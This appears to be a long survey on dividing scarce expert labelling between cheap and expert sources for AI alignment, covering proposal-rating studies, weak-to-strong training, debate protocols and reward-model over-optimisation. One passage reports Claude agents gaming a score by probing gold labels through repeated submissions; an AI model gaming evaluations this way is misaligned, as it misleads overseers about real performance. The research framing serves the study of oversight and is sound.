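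A model sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A conversation can settle most of these quickly. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. In one exchange, a researcher favoured checking whether attacks that get past a model's safety training leave traces, because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought the idea lacked novelty. After talking, she gave both their favourites the same score but still ranked hers first, and he kept his order.

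### From the ratings to 92 labels

Each gold label in the final test comes from a single researcher, whom Baig and colleagues call the anchor rater, rather than from a vote. A label qualifies if the anchor rater was strongly confident in both sets of scores after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The two-point rule raised agreement on same-question pairs from 68% to 83% but left only 18 comparisons.

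To get more pairs, the team also compared proposals written for different questions. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team drew one score for each from people who had not discussed that proposal with the anchor rater, and checked which score was higher. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Seven pairs had tied scores. In the rest, the other researchers' scores matched the gold label 77% of the time.

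Baig and colleagues think that estimate is slightly low, because two people may use the five-point scale differently. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. But the estimate could also be too high, because the team tested their filters on the same ratings that supplied the labels, and a new group of researchers might agree less. Four proposals account for many of the pairs, and without them agreement is about 70%.

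The labels took a fair amount of expert time. The researchers spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on each group of five questions, so the total was:

9 groups × 4 researchers × 2.5 hours = 90 hours

That is about one hour per retained pair, not counting recruitment, reading the instructions or writing the proposals. This is little time for an expert label of this kind, mainly because the team could reuse a proposal's score in several pairs.

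### How the models did

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. Kimi K3 matched 59% and Grok 4.5 matched 58%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, most of the models did not do measurably better or worse than guessing. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason.

Some of the errors arose because the models gave much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. Their instructions, which the human researchers also received, said that every proposal answered its question well enough and that they should judge the idea itself. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs of proposals answering different questions, but only 31% of the 18 pairs answering the same question. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points across five models.

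None of the newer models in the study beat Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July 2026, scored 51% and 48%, although Baig and colleagues place them at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. Judging proposals may be a separate skill that current training neglects. Alternatively, the labels may depend heavily on the tastes of a few people, since two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92. Those tastes cannot fully explain the result, because other researchers agreed with those labels well above chance.

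The 60% and 77% figures are also not directly comparable, because the human labels come from people who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model answered alone. A fairer comparison would be with researchers working alone, who agreed only 53% of the time, although that figure covers all the same-question pairs, not just the clear ones.

### Which cases the filter removes

Baig and colleagues filtered for cases where people agree because, on tasks that nobody can verify, human judgement has to serve as the truth, and it is unclear what the truth should be when people disagree. A test built on coin-flip labels would be useless, since even a perfect judge would score about 50%.

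But the test covers few of the choices that a research manager faces. Three proposals for each of 45 questions make 135 same-question pairs, and the test includes only 18 of them. A manager choosing among three plans for the same problem will usually be comparing proposals like those in the other 117 pairs, where the researchers were unsure, saw little difference, or both. Better judgement may well be most valuable for these decisions, and a model could be useless at them even if it scored 90% on the clear pairs.

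Filtering on confidence also gives some researchers more influence over the labels than others. Before the limit on repeated proposals, one researcher supplied 110 of the 166 labels, and four supplied none. The limit reduced that researcher's share to 38 of 92. The ratings don't show that the most confident researcher was the most accurate. Confident labels also don't always match the consensus. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the comparisons with other researchers contradicted the gold label.

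For contested items, a team can keep the whole spread of opinion in the label. If three of four experts prefer proposal A, the label is 75% for A, and a model scores well if it gives a probability near that. This tests whether a model can predict when experts will disagree. The label doesn't show who is right, and four opinions give only a rough estimate of what the wider field thinks.

When partners discuss their ratings, one may defer to the other because they are senior or merely insistent. Comparing the results with the other pair keeps this from inflating the measured agreement, but the label can still be wrong. If a forceful researcher talks a partner out of a correct view, two of the four ratings are wrong. Agreement fell among weak- and medium-confidence ratings, perhaps because some pairs had drifted towards private opinions, though the fall could also be noise. The comparison also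 cannot detect beliefs that all ten researchers share, and they came from just two organisations in the same field.

### Is ten minutes enough?

Readers of the study objected that the researchers had too little time. Each group of five questions contained 15 proposals, so a researcher had six minutes to read and score each one and another four to discuss it. The proposals are only about 280 words long, but judging one well may require looking up earlier work or thinking through how an experiment could fail.

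Other results from Baig and colleagues support the objection. In a side comparison of proposals of about 500 words, some written by people and some by models, reviewers did not discuss the proposals or rate their confidence. Agreement was around 50%, and Baig and colleagues concluded that reviewers would have needed more time and a discussion stage. In an informal trial in December 2025, they entered two model-written proposals in a real selection round for the fellowship. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and no selector noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues attribute the middling result partly to the models' ability and partly to the limits of reviewing a proposal in 30 minutes or less.

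More time would probably reduce the disagreements that come from misreading or from not knowing the literature, which together made up about a quarter of the total. It is less clear that more time would change how people weigh novelty against tractability. A small study could test this by giving some of the same proposals to new researchers for an hour each and checking whether they agree with one another more often than the first group did.

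### Writing guidelines and calibrating raters

The instructions for *TASTE* are a good current example of how to prepare specialists for a fuzzy task. The researchers take the role of a mentor ranking projects for two fellows with four months and a fixed computing budget. The scale uses familiar comparisons: 1 is a typical idea from a language model, 3 is what a research scholar might suggest over lunch, and 5 is the level of an experienced full-time researcher. The instructions also include a proposal that would have earned a 5 at a stated date.

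Under the instructions, raters should also overlook a poor choice of dataset, because it is easy to fix later, but mark down a proposal that adds nothing to a well-known paper. They may skip a question outside their expertise, and they should call two proposals equal unless they have a real preference.

All this still produced only 53% agreement when people worked alone, so a team should not expect a careful document to be enough. The video project described earlier calibrated its annotators with exams that had official answers. On a fuzzy task there are none, so calibration has to work through the disagreements themselves. A reasonable procedure, given these results, is as follows:

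1. Write the guidelines, with a described level for each score, a worked example and a list of faults to ignore.
2. Have every rater judge the same small batch alone, with ties allowed and confidence recorded.
3. Measure agreement, discuss the differences and sort them by cause. Misreadings call for clearer items, and different weightings call for a rule in the guidelines. Different factual expectations call for evidence or a narrower specialist.
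4. Revise the guidelines and repeat with new items until agreement stops rising.
5. In the main round, keep both the first and the revised scores, and compare them with those of raters who took no part in the discussion.

In step 3, a team can raise agreement by imposing a rule. If the guidelines say that novelty counts double, raters will agree more, but their labels will reflect the view of whoever wrote the rule rather than what the field would prefer. That is fine when the team wants to measure one stated standard.

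Baig and colleagues recommend dividing the work by narrower areas of expertise, because many disagreements came from different beliefs about how techniques behave. This would probably help, but it would also make each pool of suitable raters smaller. Only two or three people may know a new technique well, and they may all have worked on it together.

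## Dividing a fixed budget between cheap and expert labels

When only two or three people can judge an item well, they cannot judge every item, so a team has to decide which labels to buy from them and which to get more cheaply.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, described the problem in an early essay, *Efficient feedback*, on the website Arbital. Developers of image classifiers can share one labelled dataset, because a photograph of a cat keeps its label whichever model trains on it. But when people score a model's answers, the scores apply only to those answers, and as the model changes, people have to score its new ones. Christiano thought that training methods with more human involvement tended to be safer, so the expense counted against the methods he preferred. Judging enough explanations also cost so much that researchers could hardly begin to train models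 to explain their own behaviour, except in toy cases.

Christiano suggested using a reward model, preferably one that compares answers, since a fixed scale would need constant adjustment as the model being trained improved. Teams could also ask people only about the most informative cases, or combine a little feedback with a lot of cheaper data. Researchers have since measured how much the last two ideas save.

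### Ten weak labels or one expert label

A weak label is a cheap label that is right more often than chance but less often than an expert's. Mallen and Belrose priced an expert label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10, then looked for the best way to divide a budget between them. The dollars are made-up units, since real expert labels cost far more.

The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. The correct answer was yes for half of the test items, so guessing would score 50%. A small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, supplied the weak labels. Llama-3 8B, which is 16 times larger, was trained first on the weak labels and then on a separate set of expert labels. Each stage ended when the model stopped improving on validation items, whose labels also counted towards the budget.

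Averaged over five tasks, three patterns emerged:

- **Up to $64, weak labels only.** The money buys 64 expert labels, which are too few to train on, or 640 weak ones. Weak labels are right often enough to push the model in the right direction, and at this stage it still gains from each extra batch.
- **At $256 and $512, a mixture.** The team can now afford enough weak labels for the model to learn nearly everything it can from them. After that, the next dollar does more good on expert labels, but there is too little money to rely on expert labels alone.
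- **From $1,024, expert labels only.** There are enough of them to train the model almost as far as it will go, so weak labels have little to add.

Mallen and Belrose also varied the price of a weak label. These are the best accuracies at each budget, averaged over three of the tasks:

| Budget | Weak labels at $0.50 | Weak labels at $0.10 | Weak labels at $0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $65 | 56% | 70% | 74% |
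| $257 | 63% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 87% | 87% |

With a budget of $257 and weak labels at ten cents each, the best mixture had about nine weak labels for every expert one (roughly 1,200 and 135), which split the money about evenly. With $1,025, weak labels made up only about 4% of the spending in the best mixture. Cutting the price of a weak label from ten cents to one cent helped with a $65 budget but made no difference with the larger ones.

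Spending the whole $257 on expert labels was always an option, so the 63% in the table's $0.50 column is the most that expert labels alone could have reached. The mixture with ten-cent labels did at least 14 points better.

However, most of that advantage disappeared when Mallen and Belrose added two labelled examples to the prompt before every item. It hardly mattered whether the examples were labelled correctly, so they probably helped by making the task clear. With them, expert labels alone reached 73% for $257 and the mixture stayed at 77%. The 73% had a standard deviation of 10 points across training runs, so the remaining gap could be noise. A team should probably try adding examples to the prompt before paying for a thousand weak labels.

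### Larger models need fewer labels

Mallen and Belrose used MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, to study how model size changes the best split. Their weak labels were 70.2% accurate. Training on 256 or even 1,024 expert labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but the same amounts of training data elicited most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten expert labels, the fewest OpenAI's training service accepted, so for that model expert labels alone were best at every budget tested.

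This makes sense if training mostly brings out knowledge already in the model. After training on a few dozen labelled questions, models often answered unrelated new questions better, though the labels could not have taught them those answers. Larger models contain more knowledge and need less prompting to use it, so both boundaries should move to smaller budgets as models grow. Mallen and Belrose call their evidence for this shift weak, partly because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o-mini to follow instructions, while the Llama models had no such training.

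These models are all old, and current models would presumably need even fewer labels on the same tests. But ten labels cannot elicit knowledge that a model lacks, and models may have much less relevant knowledge about the research proposals in *TASTE*, where the best model matched 60% of the gold labels.

### What the prices leave out

This study used the tests' existing answer keys as its "expert" labels instead of collecting labels from experts, so the labels were nearly always right and never contradicted one another. Real expert labels on fuzzy tasks are much noisier. If other experts would reject a quarter of them, they lose part of their advantage over weak labels, and weak labels are probably worth buying over a wider range of budgets.

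The weak labels were also cheaper than they would be in practice. The small model that produced them had first trained on 8,000 items from the answer keys, which would cost $8,000 at the study's own prices. That is about eight times the budget at which expert labels alone became the best choice. Leaving out this cost is reasonable if the small model stands in for something a team already has, such as crowd workers or an ordinary chatbot.

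A mixture of cheap and expert labels did best at budgets equal to the cost of 256 to 512 expert labels. At $300 per usable label, as in the invented security project described earlier, that is about $77,000 to $154,000. A budget that buys only 92 expert labels, the number in *TASTE*, falls between those where cheap labels alone did best and those where a mixture did. Many alignment experiments probably have budgets of about that size, so cheap labels are worth considering even though they lose their value at larger budgets.

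Mallen and Belrose could not test what it takes to get a model above 99% accuracy, because the answer keys contain too many errors. For a model that checks code for security flaws, the gains above 99% may matter most.

### Training with no expert labels

In the extreme case, the stronger model gets no expert labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this case at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise models whose knowledge exceeds their own. A small model took the human supervisor's place and labelled a set of items. The researchers then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.

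They measured success as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on gold labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

Student models nearly always outperformed the weaker models that supervised them. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and what GPT-4 achieves with correct labels. But when the task was to predict which chatbot answer people preferred, students recovered only about 10% of the gap, and rarely more than 20%. This is the most worrying result for alignment, because reward models learn from this kind of label.

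A student can outperform its supervisor because it already has some ability at the task and the supervisor's mistakes are hard to learn. Larger students copied fewer of those mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues strengthened the effect by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the weak labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The confidence reward did not help smaller students, and Mallen and Belrose later found no benefit with Llama-3 8B.

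Students also tended to get worse if they trained for too long. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the student picked up the supervisor's errors. When Burns and colleagues used gold labels to choose the best moment to stop, PGR rose by about 5 percentage points on chatbot preferences and 15 on the language tasks. They count this as cheating because their method is supposed to work without gold labels. A team that can afford a few expert labels is free to use them this way, and this may be one of the best uses for them.

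Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why supervising superhuman models may be harder than their experiments suggest. Future models will probably be good at predicting what people would say, so they may learn to imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 learned to imitate GPT-2's. GPT-4 was also trained on a lot of human writing that contains correct answers to tasks like the ones tested, but nobody has written answers to superhuman tasks.

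### What has changed since 2023

Researchers have since found ways to get much more from weak labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) discard the labels that are probably wrong. Using a dataset with an answer key, they train a small network to predict from the weak model's internal activations whether the model's answer is correct. They then apply the network to a similar dataset without an answer key and keep only the labels with the highest scores.

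On tests of general knowledge, OLMo 2 13B scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on unfiltered weak labels and 80.9% after training on filtered ones. Training on the same number of gold labels gave 81.2%. The gain from filtering was smaller for Qwen3 14B, which scored 86.0% with unfiltered labels and 87.1% with filtered ones, about the same as with gold labels.

Filtering labels with the help of a neighbouring dataset comes close to replacing expert labels on the target dataset, but the neighbouring dataset needs plenty of gold labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used MMLU to filter labels for other multiple-choice tests. The filter worked less well when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. For a fuzzy task such as judging research plans, there may be no neighbouring dataset with reliable answers.

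Results improved on preference labels too, where students had done worst in 2023. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Two of the agents' best methods also worked on mathematics, but only one of them worked on coding.

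The agents' students trained without gold labels, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR, which depends on gold labels. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in the score. The PGR of 0.97 therefore partly reflects information from the gold labels. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the better methods on production data for Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. A team with no gold labels could not have run this search, because the agents would have had no score to improve.

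Some methods use no weak supervisor. In the algorithm from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model labels a whole dataset, and a program resolves any contradictions between the labels. The algorithm then splits the dataset into parts. For each part, a copy of the model trains on the labels of all the other parts, then relabels that part. After several rounds, the model should be able to predict the labels from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) lists this algorithm among several methods that have matched training on gold labels.

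Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) doubt that those successes will carry over to real problems. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they point out that the usual tests have about equal numbers of true and false items, a definite answer to each, and no feature more prominent than truth. They built datasets without these properties. In one, a character in the prompt agrees with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random. In another, nearly all the computer commands used for training are harmless, as they would be in a real search for malicious ones. A third mixes maths problems with political opinions to test whether a method is less confident when no answer is correct.

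No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. On a set of statements by politicians and others, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even though the prompt asked about factual accuracy. The models tested were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and stronger ones might do better. Canavan and colleagues could see the failures only because they had gold labels for the test items. Without gold labels, they would have had a consistent set of labels and no sign that it measured the wrong property.

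*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a few expert labels can be so useful here. Li and Cai ask which of several weak supervisors a student should learn from. The most accurate is not always the best choice, because the student cannot represent some kinds of error and so does not inherit them. In their example, two supervisors answer every item the same way in two situations, but the correct answers differ between the situations. A student that learns from the first supervisor improves on it in one situation and does worse than it in the other. The team cannot tell which situation it is in from unlabelled items, however many it has.

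A few expert labels may be enough to decide how much weight to give each weak supervisor. In Li and Cai's analysis, the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are, not on how complex the student is. They also show that weak supervisors and a few expert labels together beat any method that uses the expert labels alone when two conditions hold: the expert labels are few compared with the complexity of what the student must learn, and a good combination of the supervisors already captures most of it. This closely resembles Mallen and Belrose's mixed range. The proofs cover students that respond linearly to their labels, which only roughly describes fine-tuning a language model.

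### Which items should the experts label?

Instead of labelling items chosen at random, experts can label the items on which the model is least sure, a method called uncertainty sampling. In Mallen and Belrose's version, the model trains on weak labels and then gives each remaining item a probability of being true. The experts label the items with probabilities closest to 50%, because labelling an item that the model already rates at 99% would probably teach it little.

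The measured gain from uncertainty sampling over random selection was small. At $257, uncertainty sampling reached 79% and random selection 77%, with standard deviations across training runs of one and two points. At $65, the best plan bought no expert labels, so there were no items to select. At $1,025 and above, the two methods did equally well. Ye and Benton found no benefit from selecting samples for their reward model.

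The delay mentioned earlier may well outweigh that small gain. In the security example, if each item is judged by just one of the ten part-time specialists, 135 labels take nearly 68 hours of work, and training stops for more than a week. If the items were chosen at random, the specialists could have finished labeling them before training began.

Uncertainty sampling may also work worse with real experts than with answer keys. Some items confuse a model because they are ambiguous, and experts disagree about those too, while an answer key is as reliable on them as on any other item. A team that sends its experts only the items the model is most uncertain about could therefore be paying for the least reliable labels in the dataset.

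Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025) avoid most of the delay in *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*. They measure how confident a pretrained model is on each type of task and take more examples from the types where its confidence is low. Because they measure confidence before fine-tuning, experts can label all the examples in one batch. They report annotation savings of up to 80% compared with existing methods, while matching or beating the best of them. The saving applies to training a model on a wide mixture of tasks, since an experiment on a single task would have no types to choose between.

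If experts differ in price and knowledge, the team must also decide which expert labels each question. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) chooses questions and experts together by looking for the set of question-expert pairs that improves the model most within the budget. For example, a senior cardiologist might be worth the fee for a difficult heart tracing but not for a sore throat.

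### When each specialist can only rule out an answer

Some questions cross so many fields that no single specialist can answer them. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient, but can often rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from labels that only rule out a wrong answer.

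Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the team picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that field. A "yes" gives the correct answer. A "no" rules out one option, and those cases are enough to estimate accuracy:

1. Let A be the model's accuracy, and q the share of these cases in which the model picks the ruled-out option.
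2. When the model is right, it never picks that option, because the option is wrong.
3. When the model is wrong, it has picked one of K − 1 wrong options. The ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of them, so the two coincide with probability 1 / (K − 1).
4. Therefore q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), which rearranges to:

A = 1 − (K − 1)q

If there are four options and the model picks the ruled-out one 10% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%.

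A "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the team needs more of them. To get the same precision as n ordinary labels, it needs:

n × (1 + (K − 2) / A)

With four options and a model that is 70% accurate, it takes about 3.9 labels that rule out an option to match one label that gives the right answer. Ruling out an option therefore saves money only if it costs about a quarter as much as finding the right answer, or less. This ratio grows quickly with the number of options and the model's error rate, and is 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

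A team would normally use the "yes" answers as well. If it asks 400 four-option questions, about 100 will get a "yes" and 300 a "no". Yin and colleagues estimate accuracy from each group and average the two results, giving more weight to the more precise one. At 70% accuracy, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. Full answers to all 400 questions would reduce it to 2.3.

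Step 3 assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. Choosing the specialist at random guarantees this, but a busy team might prefer whoever is free or can answer fastest. Suppose each question has one tempting wrong answer, which accounts for all the model's mistakes, and the specialists rule out only the absurd ones. The model then never picks a ruled-out option, so q is zero and the formula gives an accuracy of 100% however often the model is wrong.

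The specialists' "no" must also be reliable. With four options, every percentage point of error in q moves the estimate by three points. Yin and colleagues made the specialists' answers from existing answer keys, so every "no" was correct, and they did not test how reliable people's answers would be. On a set of medical abstracts sorted by disease, the estimate from ruled-out options was 68.8%, against 70.4% from ordinary labels. They also used such estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three tests.

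The method suits problems that an organisation has already divided among its staff. Yin and colleagues give the example of a software fault, where each component's engineers can say that the fault is not in theirs. The method seems harder to apply to a research proposal, which has no list of possible answers with one specialist for each.

### How little of a debate must a judge read?

Another way to save expert time is to have AI models direct the expert to the one point that matters. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge decides which is right. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits the judge must read, from the question's input and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict. The debate can be any length.

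Their main theorem is:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

Here f is a yes-or-no question about an input of n bits, and DQC(f) is its Debate Query Complexity. PSPACE/poly is, roughly, the class of questions that a computer can answer with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, given some fixed advice for each input length. It includes problems that nobody knows how to solve in a practical amount of time. Earlier work showed that the questions in this class are the ones that debates of manageable length can settle. The theorem shows that the judge also needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of n.

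The proof relies on cross-examination:

1. The debaters, Alice and Bob, hold their debate as usual.
2. Alice writes out every step of the calculation that the judge would have made to reach a verdict.
3. Bob either accepts the calculation or names one step that he says is wrong.
4. The judge reads which step Bob named, looks up Alice's result for it and the two values that went into it, and checks that single step.

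Bob has no wrong step to name if Alice's calculation is correct, but if she has cheated, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest Bob will find it. The judge reads log₂ m bits to learn which of the m steps Bob named and three more to check it, which is about 23 bits for a calculation of a million steps. The judge cannot do much better, because any question whose answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input requires reading at least log₂ n bits. Letting the judge pick what to read at random saves at most a few bits.

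The theorem assumes that the judge follows a fixed rule and never makes a mistake, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. For expert labels, the assumption about the judge matters most. Most of the 23 bits only specify where to look, so the verdict depends on one small check. A person who checks individual steps correctly 99.9% of the time would still get about 1,000 of the million wrong, and a dishonest Bob could look for one of those. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the role of human judgement and whether debates between real language models need as little reading.

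*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) brings human judgement into the theory. In its protocol, Alice supports a claim with smaller claims, and Bob chooses one of them to dispute. Alice then has to support that claim in the same way, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge directly.

Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and she says two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random from the two thirds she cited, he has at least a (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding one of these. But if she says 50 papers out of 99 support her, one misdescribed paper would overturn the claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument depends too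 heavily on individual pieces of evidence. This seems a sensible rule for people too, since an argument that fails if one fuzzy judgement is wrong does not deserve much confidence.

Li and colleagues measure this dependence with a number ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. If the argument has d levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim is at least 1 in ρᵈ, so repeating the debate a modest multiple of ρᵈ times will almost certainly expose Alice. With ρ = 4 and three levels, ρᵈ is 64, whereas checking every claim, with 99 at each level, would take about 970,000 judgements. They also prove a matching lower bound: no protocol can succeed with substantially fewer queries if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

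In this model, a person gives one fixed answer to each question, and that answer counts as the truth. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed only 53% of the time when they worked alone, so the winner of a debate about their proposals could depend on which of them judged it.

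## Reward models and rubrics that carry an expert's judgement further

An expert whose judgement a team trusts can grade perhaps a few thousand outputs, but training a model can take hundreds of thousands of grades. An automated grader has to supply the rest. This can be a reward model trained on the expert's grades, or a language model that applies criteria the expert has written down. Either can work well at first, but training reinforces whatever the grader rewards, including outputs it rewards by mistake, and enough training leads to over-optimisation.

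### Measuring over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a classic OpenAI study, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. The experiment needed precise scores at many points in many training runs, and human labels would have cost too much. The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those choices. They then optimised a language model against one of these and tracked its score from the gold model.

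They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, and simple formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, and d is the distance from the original model, measured as the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

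For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and the gain is 0.8 standard deviations. Picking the best of 22,000 answers raises d to 3 and reduces the gain to 0.6. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

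Part of the problem is noise. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error, picking the highest-scoring answer partly selects for errors that raise the score, so true quality improves less than the score does. But under fairly general assumptions, noise alone would never make quality fall. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mostly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

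More labels reduced over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and training four times on the same data did not help. This threshold probably doesn't apply to current graders, because a modern chatbot can grade a story before it has seen any labels, while the reward models of 2022 had to learn the whole task of grading from the comparisons.

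The experiment measures the gap between two reward models, so it leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want. Training against labels from real people could go wrong because of both gaps at once.

### Retraining the reward model

If the trouble comes from unfamiliar outputs, an obvious remedy is to periodically label some of the new outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that covering the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds βd log k to the gold score if α and β stay the same.

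Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small models, again using a larger reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and most methods gained little after the third round. Retraining the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the language model from its original state each round was also safer than continuing to train it, since a model that had over-optimised early often failed to recover.

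### The loop in Ye and Benton's experiments

Ye and Benton took the same idea further in May 2026 by collecting written critiques as well as scores. They ran it on two tasks:

- **Short stories.** Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote stories of about 1,000 words on a suggested topic. Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert.
- **Plans for alignment experiments.** Claude Haiku 4.5 read a research proposal and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, which one person had to be able to finish in about a week. The roughly 360 proposals came from two training programmes for AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.5 played the expert, on a scale where 50 meant a plan that a median alignment researcher might write.

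In each case the everyday grader was a copy of the small model, which I will call the weak grader only in the sense that its judgement is worse than the expert's. The loop runs as follows:

1. Train the model against the weak grader for a fixed number of steps.
2. Have the expert score about 100 new outputs. If the average has not clearly fallen, return to step 1.
3. If it has fallen, stop and collect the expert's written critiques and scores on fresh outputs.
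4. Use them to update the weak grader.
5. Continue training against the updated grader.

Ye and Benton measured success as the performance gap recovered, as Burns and colleagues did for weak supervisors. Here 0% is the expert's average score for the model before training, and 100% is the score the model reached when the expert graded every output, roughly 100,000 in all. The full gap was 39 points out of 100 on stories and 18 on plans. The results were:

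| Method | Short stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak grader alone | 8% | 39% |
| Updating the grader's prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the grader | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Even the "weak grader alone" figures include some help from the expert, who checked the model every 50 to 100 steps to find the best stopping point.

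### Changing the prompt or changing the grader

The prompting method gave the weak grader a rubric, a written list of criteria and scoring instructions. A strong language model wrote the rubric from about ten outputs that both graders had marked. The rubrics varied a lot in quality, so Ye and Benton generated 10 or 20 at a time and averaged the scores from the best three. They chose those three by comparing the weak grader's scores with the expert's on 800 to 960 further outputs.

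Nearly all the improvement on stories came before the second update. Under the later rubrics, almost every story soon scored close to full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from. On plans, prompting did no better than the weak grader with its original instructions. The difference between 39% and 35% is less than one point on the expert's scale, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so I would treat it as a tie.

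Fine-tuning changes the grader's weights so that it learns to write critiques like the expert's. These graders were more robust, so Ye and Benton skipped the check in step 2 and updated them at fixed intervals. For stories, the version that used the fewest expert samples started with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update, while the version that recovered the whole gap started with 20,000 and added 10,000 at each update. Starting with far fewer than 3,000 would have been counterproductive, because fine-tuning on a small number of critiques made the weak grader agree with the expert less than before.

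A further test shows why the updates mattered. Ye and Benton used graders from successive rounds to train the original story model from scratch, one grader per run. The first grader, which had been given critiques only of the original model's stories, did not recover the full gap. The second and third, which had also been given critiques of stories written after some optimisation, both recovered it. An expert who grades a few thousand outputs before training starts is therefore probably less useful than one who grades the same number at intervals during training.

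### Why critiques beat bare scores

Ye and Benton also trained a grader only on the expert's numbers, with as many samples as in their largest story run. The model over-optimised against this grader within 200 steps of every update. But a grader trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and numbers, given the same amount of data.

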